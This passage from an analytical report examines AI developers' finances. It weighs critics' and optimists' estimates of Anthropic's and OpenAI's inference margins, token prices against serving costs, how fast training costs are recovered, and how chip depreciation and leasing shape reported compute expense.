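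In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter. Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, argued that the profit came from a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. He predicted that Anthropic would lose money again at the full price.

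The discount could account for all of Anthropic's operating profit, which was $974 million in the final accounts. Two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so if SpaceX charged less than about 61 percent of that, Anthropic would have made a loss at full price. This assumes that Anthropic received all the capacity from the start. If the fee was lower because SpaceX delivered fewer chips, there was no discount per chip.

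The discount could not have hidden a loss on the tokens themselves. Even if Anthropic paid SpaceX nothing for May and June, adding the full $2.5 billion would have raised the quarter's compute expense, including training, from $5.6 billion to $8.1 billion, or 70 percent of the $11.6 billion in revenue.

Zitron also suggested that Anthropic might have improved its results for the quarter by booking prepaid tokens and annual contracts as revenue before delivering them, or by cutting back on training. American accounting rules generally don't allow companies to book revenue early in this way, and the accounts list $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet booked at the end of September. Outsiders can't check whether it cut back on training, because Anthropic doesn't report how much it spends on training each quarter.

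Zitron also could not reconcile the leaked revenue figures with a March 2026 court statement in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put revenue to date at more than $5 billion. He thought that either the leaks were wrong or Rao had understated revenue by billions. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of the prospectus, lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. These add up to $5.01 billion, so Rao was probably counting only up to the end of 2025.

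### PitchBook's 44 percent

The investment data firm PitchBook made a more favourable estimate in June 2026. Anthropic had spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. PitchBook subtracted these from a dollar and called the results gross margins, of about 29 and 44 percent. Anthropic's computing costs include training and research, so the forecast 44 percent was a lower limit on the inference margin. The accounts later showed 52 percent for the same measure, because revenue was higher and computing costs were lower than Anthropic had forecast.

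PitchBook also took the discount seriously, but argued that even if it explained half of the 15-cent improvement, the other half would last. It considered the third quarter the real test, because Anthropic would then be paying SpaceX the full price. Compute expense rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, reversing a little over two fifths of the improvement since the first quarter. That left 42 percent of revenue after compute, just above the 40 percent that PitchBook thought necessary to justify Anthropic's valuation at the time.

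In the same note, PitchBook guesses that large API customers might bring in margins of 15 to 25 percent and light subscribers more than 60 percent. This reverses the usual claim that API customers pay for subscribers. PitchBook gives no evidence for the API figure, and that figure can't be right for API customers on average. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's usage-based revenue exceeded its whole compute expense by 28 percent of that revenue. Individual customers with large discounts could still fall in PitchBook's range.

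### Revenue per megawatt

Some investors compare revenue with electrical power instead of tokens, since data centre capacity is usually measured in megawatts or gigawatts. Tunguz estimates that Anthropic's revenue in 2026 was $50 million a year per megawatt, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million. That gives a margin of 70 to 80 percent.

A rough calculation supports the top of that cost range:

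1. Suppose that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. One megawatt then powers 500 chips.
2. At $3.60 per chip-hour, the rent assumed earlier for a GB300 rack, 500 chips cost $15.8 million a year.
3. Subtracting this from $50 million of revenue leaves a margin of 68 percent.

The result depends on which megawatts the estimate counts. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. At $50 million per megawatt, that revenue would take about 920 megawatts, which would cost $9 billion to $14 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute expense was running at more than $22 billion a year, so the estimate implies that 40 to 60 percent of the computing served customers. In Anthropic's own accounts, the share was only 27 percent in the first half. Dividing revenue by all of Anthropic's megawatts would give $21 million to $31 million each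 and would only reproduce the 52 percent minimum margin.

Tunguz notes that a margin of 70 to 80 percent is far above the operating margin of about 5 percent that Anthropic was expected to earn in that quarter. The difference goes to training, research, staff and sales. Tunguz also puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 at minus 94 percent, meaning it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue. If that figure covers only customers' use, Anthropic sold tokens below serving cost in 2024, as critics said at the time.

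### Are the cheapest prices below cost?

PitchBook's claim about the whole market, in its note of July 2026, is that the lowest prices for capable models are below serving cost and that private lenders fund the difference. The claim depends on one number. PitchBook estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, and gives no source or calculation for it. It applies the midpoint, $7, to seven models from five companies:

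| Model | Output price per million tokens | PitchBook's implied margin |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | $4.25 | −65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $6 | −17% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $6 | −17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $12 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $25 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $30 | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | $50 | 86% |

The seven models very likely differ in what they cost to serve, since OpenAI designed Luna as a small model and Sol as a flagship. Ten days after PitchBook published the note, OpenAI cut Luna's output price to $1.20 per million tokens. If serving Luna cost $7, OpenAI would have chosen to lose nearly $6 on every million output tokens. DeepSeek is a clearer counterexample to a universal $7 cost. None of its models sold for more than $3.48 per million output tokens in the first seven months of 2026, yet its leaked accounts show a gross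 margin of 82.9 percent on API sales.

The margins also leave out input, which customers pay for as well. PitchBook's example of a typical task has 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At Luna's July prices of $1 and $6 per million tokens, the customer pays 13.2 cents, including 6 cents for input. At $7 per million tokens, the output costs 8.4 cents to produce. OpenAI would make money on the task if input cost it less than 80 cents per million tokens. PitchBook has no estimate for the cost of input, so it can't tell whether the task loses money.

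PitchBook also argues that a fourfold price cut in one generation of models outpaces the two- to threefold fall in serving cost that a new generation typically brings, so the rest must be subsidy. Its own figures don't support this. A model that sells for $25 and costs $7 starts with a margin of 72 percent. If the cost fell two- to threefold, to between $2.33 and $3.50, and the price fell fourfold, to $6.25, the margin would still be between 44 and 63 percent.

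The evidence that lenders cover the losses is equally indirect. PitchBook cites Anthropic's $34.5 billion of borrowing for chips and the size of the private credit market, about $3.5 trillion, but companies that expect to earn the money back also borrow to buy chips. PitchBook's argument is stronger for Meta, which could afford to sell Muse Spark at a loss because advertising funds the company, and which might gain from making rivals' models less valuable. But this only shows a motive, and without an estimate of Muse Spark's size or traffic, nobody outside Meta knows whether the price covers the cost.

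### Forecasts and results

Several of these writers made claims specific enough to compare with the accounts that Anthropic published in October and November 2026.

| Writer and date | Claim | Figure in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alderson, early 2026 | Serving costs about 10% of the API price | 15% of first-half revenue by Anthropic's accounting, 55% if all computing counts |
| Zitron, May 2026 | At SpaceX's full price the profit disappears; computing might cost $11.25 billion a quarter | Operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter; computing cost $9.9 billion |
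| PitchBook, June 2026 | Computing costs 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter | 48 cents |
| SemiAnalysis, July 2026 | Profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter | Operating loss of $567 million, or adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Tunguz, 2026 | Margin of 70 to 80% on serving customers | 85% by Anthropic's accounting, at least 45% |

The optimists' estimates of token costs were closer. Subscribers and large customers pay less than list price, so serving cost must be a smaller share of the API price than of revenue. Alderson's estimate of 10 percent of the API price is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 15 percent of revenue. The claim that a $200 plan uses $5,000 of computing requires serving cost to be near 100 percent of the API price, far above any average consistent with the accounts.

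The third-quarter forecasts are harder to judge because the result depends on how profit is defined. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, expected a profit and considered Anthropic's business model superior. DeLong, an economist, reconstructs their reasoning as an operating margin of about 10 percent on quarterly revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion. Revenue was $17.0 billion, and their forecast was right if profit is calculated before deducting the cost of employees' shares and donations. Under standard accounting, Anthropic made a loss, as Zitron had predicted.

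The size of the loss supports Zitron's reasoning less well. Without the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion while paying SpaceX's full price. Computing also cost less per dollar of revenue than in the first quarter, so Anthropic did not return to its earlier position.

After the prospectus appeared, Zitron's argument shifted from whether Anthropic loses money on the tokens it sells now to whether customers will want enough tokens in later years. Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, calls the excitement about Anthropic's cash flow irrelevant, because more than $430 billion of non-cancellable obligations have made it a different company from the one that earned the second-quarter profit. This is a reasonable worry for someone buying the shares.

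Other critics mistook a company's total loss for a loss on each sale. In September, Gruber (2026) quoted Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025 in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, then immediately wrote that anyone who believed the company was profitable was crazy. Four weeks later the prospectus reported the $974 million operating profit. The net loss can't have been mainly money spent, because according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. Kedrosky describes Anthropic as a bank with a money-losing AI business on the side, because its $1.1 billion of interest income in the first half exceeded its operating loss of more than $700 million. That operating loss also includes the cost of research and training.

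In November, *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) extended the argument to OpenAI, which had sought $30 billion from investors and raised $11 billion. Zitron compares this with the $12.1 billion that OpenAI spent in the first quarter on research and cost of revenue. Only $3.5 billion of that was cost of revenue, less than the $5.7 billion customers paid. A shortage of investors would threaten OpenAI's research budget long before it made API tokens unprofitable to sell, unless OpenAI records a very large part of its serving cost elsewhere.

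The optimists overreached when they applied one company's results to the whole industry. Palazzolo presented Anthropic's 85 percent margin as a reality check for skeptics, and it is strong evidence that Anthropic's tokens sold for more than they cost to serve in early 2026. But OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was half as large, and Anthropic's margin is no evidence about Muse Spark or Grok, the models for which PitchBook's suspicion is most plausible.

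## Whether training and the life of hardware belong in the cost

Anthropic's 85 percent margin excludes the cost of training its models. A critic can accept that API prices exceed serving cost and still argue that they are below cost once training is counted, because a company that doesn't release a new model every few months loses customers to one that does. On this view, training is a running expense, like chip rent, and token prices have to cover it. AI executives tend to leave it out. Willison (2025) quotes Altman telling reporters that OpenAI was profitable on inference and that "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company".

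The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the critics' case to Amodei in a February 2026 interview. He argued that a company that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin, because customers pay extra only while its model is better than the alternatives. If he is right, a company can't keep its inference margin without paying for the next model.

American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development as they spend the money, so OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 and Anthropic's operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 both reflect the cost of training models that customers had yet to use.

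### Models that pay for themselves

Amodei's reply is to treat each model as a separate company. He gave John Collison, who hosts the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, a deliberately simplified example in August 2025, in which each model earns its revenue in the year after its training:

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
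| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In the table, every model brings in twice what it cost to train, yet the company's loss grows about tenfold a year. The table leaves out serving costs, but Amodei included them in an example he gave Patel. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training its successor. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." Amodei presented all these numbers as illustrations. When Collison suggested that real models earn back their training costs in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claim.

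The losses in these examples come entirely from the growth in training spending. If the next model also cost $1 billion, the company in the second example would make $2 billion a year. The annual charge for training would then be $1 billion whether accountants expensed each model at once or spread its cost over the following year. Amodei expects training budgets to level off eventually. He told Patel that a few competing companies with somewhat different models could then keep their margins, much as the large cloud companies do. Patel doubted this because he thought the margins would still depend on continual progress.

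One company can't safely stop training while its rivals continue. If they all ran out of money for training at once, no better models would replace the existing ones, and companies could keep selling those at any price above serving cost. Competition would probably push prices down, but the tokens would still be worth selling.

### How long a model has to sell

A model repays its training when

tokens sold = training cost / (price per token − serving cost per token)

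Suppose the invented company, which charges $5 per million tokens and spends $2.50 serving them, paid $300 million to train its model. It has to sell 120 trillion tokens to recover that cost, which takes 12 months at 10 trillion a month. The table shows what happens if a better model replaces this one sooner. The growth rates assume sales of 10 trillion tokens in the first month and the same margin of $2.50 per million throughout.

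| Months on sale | Training cost per million tokens, at 10 trillion a month | Steady monthly sales that repay the training | Monthly sales growth that repays the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $7.50 | 30 trillion | 81% |
| 6 | $5.00 | 20 trillion | 28% |
| 8 | $3.75 | 15 trillion | 11% |
| 12 | $2.50 | 10 trillion | none |

With training included, a million tokens cost $5 if the model sells for a year and $10 if it sells for four months. The company can't know which figure is right when it sets the price. Growth would help more than the table shows if the rented chips had spare capacity, because the serving cost per token would fall.

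If the company cut its price by a fifth, to $4, and sold the same volume, it would earn $1.50 per million tokens instead of $2.50 and take 20 months instead of 12 to recover the training cost. A price can therefore be well above serving cost and still too low to recover the training cost before the model is replaced.

### Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues applied this calculation to everything OpenAI sold between August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, and December 11, when it released GPT-5.2. The table gives the detailed figures for their rounded totals of $6 billion in revenue and $4 billion in inference computing.

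| August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference computing, for paying and free users | −4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before research** | **−0.1** |
| Microsoft's assumed 20 percent of revenue | −1.2 |

The gross margin was about 30 percent, with a 90 percent range of 25 to 45 percent. After staff, marketing and administration costs, the estimated margin was minus 5 percent, with a range of minus 30 to plus 10 percent.

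Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and about 35 percent of it, or $5.3 billion, between the release of its o3 model in April and the release of GPT-5. The gross profit from GPT-5's four months was about a third of that $5.3 billion. At the same monthly profit, OpenAI would have needed about a year to recover it.

Several inputs are guesses. Sevilla and colleagues divided the year's inference cost in proportion to revenue. They assigned 40 percent of staff pay, including shares, to running the models, because 40 percent of computing went to inference. They were least sure about marketing, which they estimated by scaling up a reported 2024 figure. In March 2026, after feedback from people familiar with the matter, they revised the article to raise the inference cost and remove free users' computing from marketing.

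The most debatable choice is which research to charge to GPT-5. Counting from April leaves out spending on earlier reasoning models that contributed to it, but includes some spending on later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say there is no conceptually clean way to divide the cost. OpenAI's audited accounts later showed $19.2 billion in research and development spending for 2025. Taking 35 percent of that gives $6.7 billion, which widens the gap.

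Free users accounted for roughly half of inference computing. Treating that half as a marketing cost would raise the gross profit to just under $4 billion, still less than the $5.3 billion cost of research.

A longer selling period brings gross profit closer to research costs. Sevilla and colleagues extended the calculation through GPT-5.2's first three months, which added about $2 billion of gross profit and at least two more months of research. The totals were then about $4 billion of gross profit and more than $7 billion of research costs. They thought three more months of sales might be enough to break even, though at February's rate of $700 million a month it would take more than four months.

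This evidence goes against Altman's and Amodei's claim that each model repays its cost, at least for GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues still don't regard the model as a bad investment, because the research behind it helped build its successors and a leading model attracts customers and investors. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How fast sales must outgrow research

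In 2025, OpenAI made about $4.3 billion in gross profit after serving all users and spent an estimated $15 billion on research. Sevilla and colleagues say revenue was tripling every year, and they assume that research spending grew 2.3-fold. If both rates continued and the gross margin stayed the same, gross profit would take nearly five years to catch up with research spending, and OpenAI's annual revenue would by then exceed $2 trillion. If research spending stopped growing, gross profit would catch up in a little over a year. Whether OpenAI's prices can cover training therefore depends mostly on how long the research budget keeps growing.

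Amodei expresses the same condition in terms of computing. In another simplified example, a company buys $100 billion of computing a year, uses half to serve customers and half for training, and earns $150 billion from those customers, for a profit of $50 billion. In general, revenue exceeds the whole computing bill when the inference margin is larger than the share of computing used for training and research.

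A company's revenue covers all of its computing if its inference margin is higher than the share of its compute spending that goes to purposes other than serving customers. Anthropic's share was 73 percent in the first half of 2026, by its own accounting, but its inference margin was 85 percent, so its revenue covered all of its computing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research computing and $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Research was therefore 49 percent of its compute spending, and its margin was only 33 percent, so its revenue did not cover all of its computing.

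Amodei adds that a company chooses its total computing in advance, but demand determines how much of it goes to serving customers. If demand in his example were a third lower than expected, revenue would be $100 billion and the profit would disappear, even if prices stayed the same. The company would use the spare chips for research and train a better model.

### Three, five or six years

Serving cost also depends on a forecast of how long the chips will last. A company that buys a chip spreads the purchase price over the chip's expected useful life, and the annual charge is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight.

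To turn this into a cost per token, suppose the $40,000 includes the chip's share of the server, and electricity and the building cost another 40 cents an hour. Suppose also that the chip is always busy and generates about 10 million output tokens an hour, as each H100 did in the SGLang team's test.

| Useful life | Depreciation per hour | Total cost per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
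| 2 years | $2.28 | $2.68 | $0.27 |
| 3 years | $1.52 | $1.92 | $0.19 |
| 5 years | $0.91 | $1.31 | $0.13 |
| 6 years | $0.76 | $1.16 | $0.12 |

Writing the chip off over three years instead of six raises the cost of a token by two thirds. With a six-year write-off, the total is close to the $1.17 that SemiAnalysis estimates for a hyperscaler that owns its H100s.

In recent years Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have lengthened the useful life they assume for servers from three or four years to five or six. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, considers this a way to inflate profits. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating Oracle's profits by 26.9 percent. He assumes that companies replace their chips every two to three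 years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia, which sells the chips, replied that its customers assume four to six years based on how long they have seen the hardware last.

The chips themselves are durable. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud kept Nvidia's P100 in service until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's Azure kept the V100 until eight years after its launch. At one American computing centre, technicians replaced 0.36 percent of the A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the H100s, though the H100 figure comes from only two replacements in 146 days. The ages may also overstate how long individual chips lasted, since a cloud company may have bought many of its P100s years after the launch.

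A working chip can be too expensive to run. On the assumptions in the table, an H100 costs 40 cents an hour to run even after its owner has written it off. At 54 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis's comparison implies that these running costs alone are about $0.20 per million tokens, more than twice the full cost on a GB200 rack. In the slower SGLang tests, the H100's running costs are about $0.04 per million output tokens and the GB200's full cost is about $0.06, so the older chip is still worth using. A chip's useful life therefore depends on the work available for it and on whether there are enough newer chips to replace it. The rise in H100 rents during 2026 shows that the shortage kept old chips valuable, but Rajgopal warns that prices taken during a shortage can be misleading.

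Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees that longer lives are evidence of manipulation. Accounting rules base a chip's life on how long the company expects to use it, so companies with different plans can reach different estimates. In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. Amazon also took about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early. Cooper thinks such visible charges discourage companies from choosing unrealistic lives.

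Resale value also affects the annual cost. If a company sells the $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, it depreciates only $24,000, or $8,000 a year. That is the same annual charge as writing the chip off completely over five years.

Zeoli and Cooper both think that early depreciation charges may be too low even if the useful lives are right. Zeoli's reason is that a GPU earns most of its money early, while companies usually charge the same amount every year. Under a common method that charges more in the early years, the six-year chip's tokens would cost $0.17 per million in the first year and $0.06 in the last, instead of $0.12 throughout. A company whose fleet is growing fast has mostly young chips, so equal annual charges make its serving cost look lower than it would under the front-loaded method.

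AI developers that rent their computing don't estimate how long the hardware will last, but the owner's estimate influences the rent. If owners have overestimated it, they may be renting out chips below cost, and a developer can then sell tokens at a profit while the owner later takes the loss. Suppose all of Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 reflected a six-year life, and a three-year life would have raised that expense by two thirds. With the shorter life, Anthropic's inference margin would have been about 76 percent instead of 85. Revenue would still have exceeded total compute expense, but by 9 percent of revenue instead of 45.

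### Renting and leasing

Anthropic is beginning to carry more hardware costs in its own accounts. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, until recently it mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it accounts for these leases more like purchases.

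Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Most of the lenders receive 5.75 percent interest, and Broadcom covers part of any loss they suffer. Lenders without that protection receive 8.5 percent.

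Leasing chips and buying the same computing as a service can produce different expenses in a given year, even when the payments are identical. In a simplified example, a company leases $1 billion of chips for five years at 5.75 percent interest and pays $236 million a year. If it bought the computing as a service for that price, it would record a compute expense of $236 million a year. Under the accounting rules for leases that resemble a purchase, it instead records $200 million a year for the use of the chips, plus interest that falls from $58 million in the first year to $13 million in the last. The total expense is about 9 percent higher than the payment in the first year and 10 percent lower in the fifth.

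Interest usually appears below the operating result, so the company's compute expense would fall by 15 percent and its revenue per dollar of compute would rise by 18 percent, although it paid the same cash. Anyone who compares Anthropic's margins before and after the change will have to add the interest back to compute expense.

Little of this had appeared in the accounts by the middle of 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while leases worth $321.4 billion, due to start between 2026 and 2028, had not yet begun. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the Broadcom leases, so it will still be paying for them after it has replaced the chips several times.
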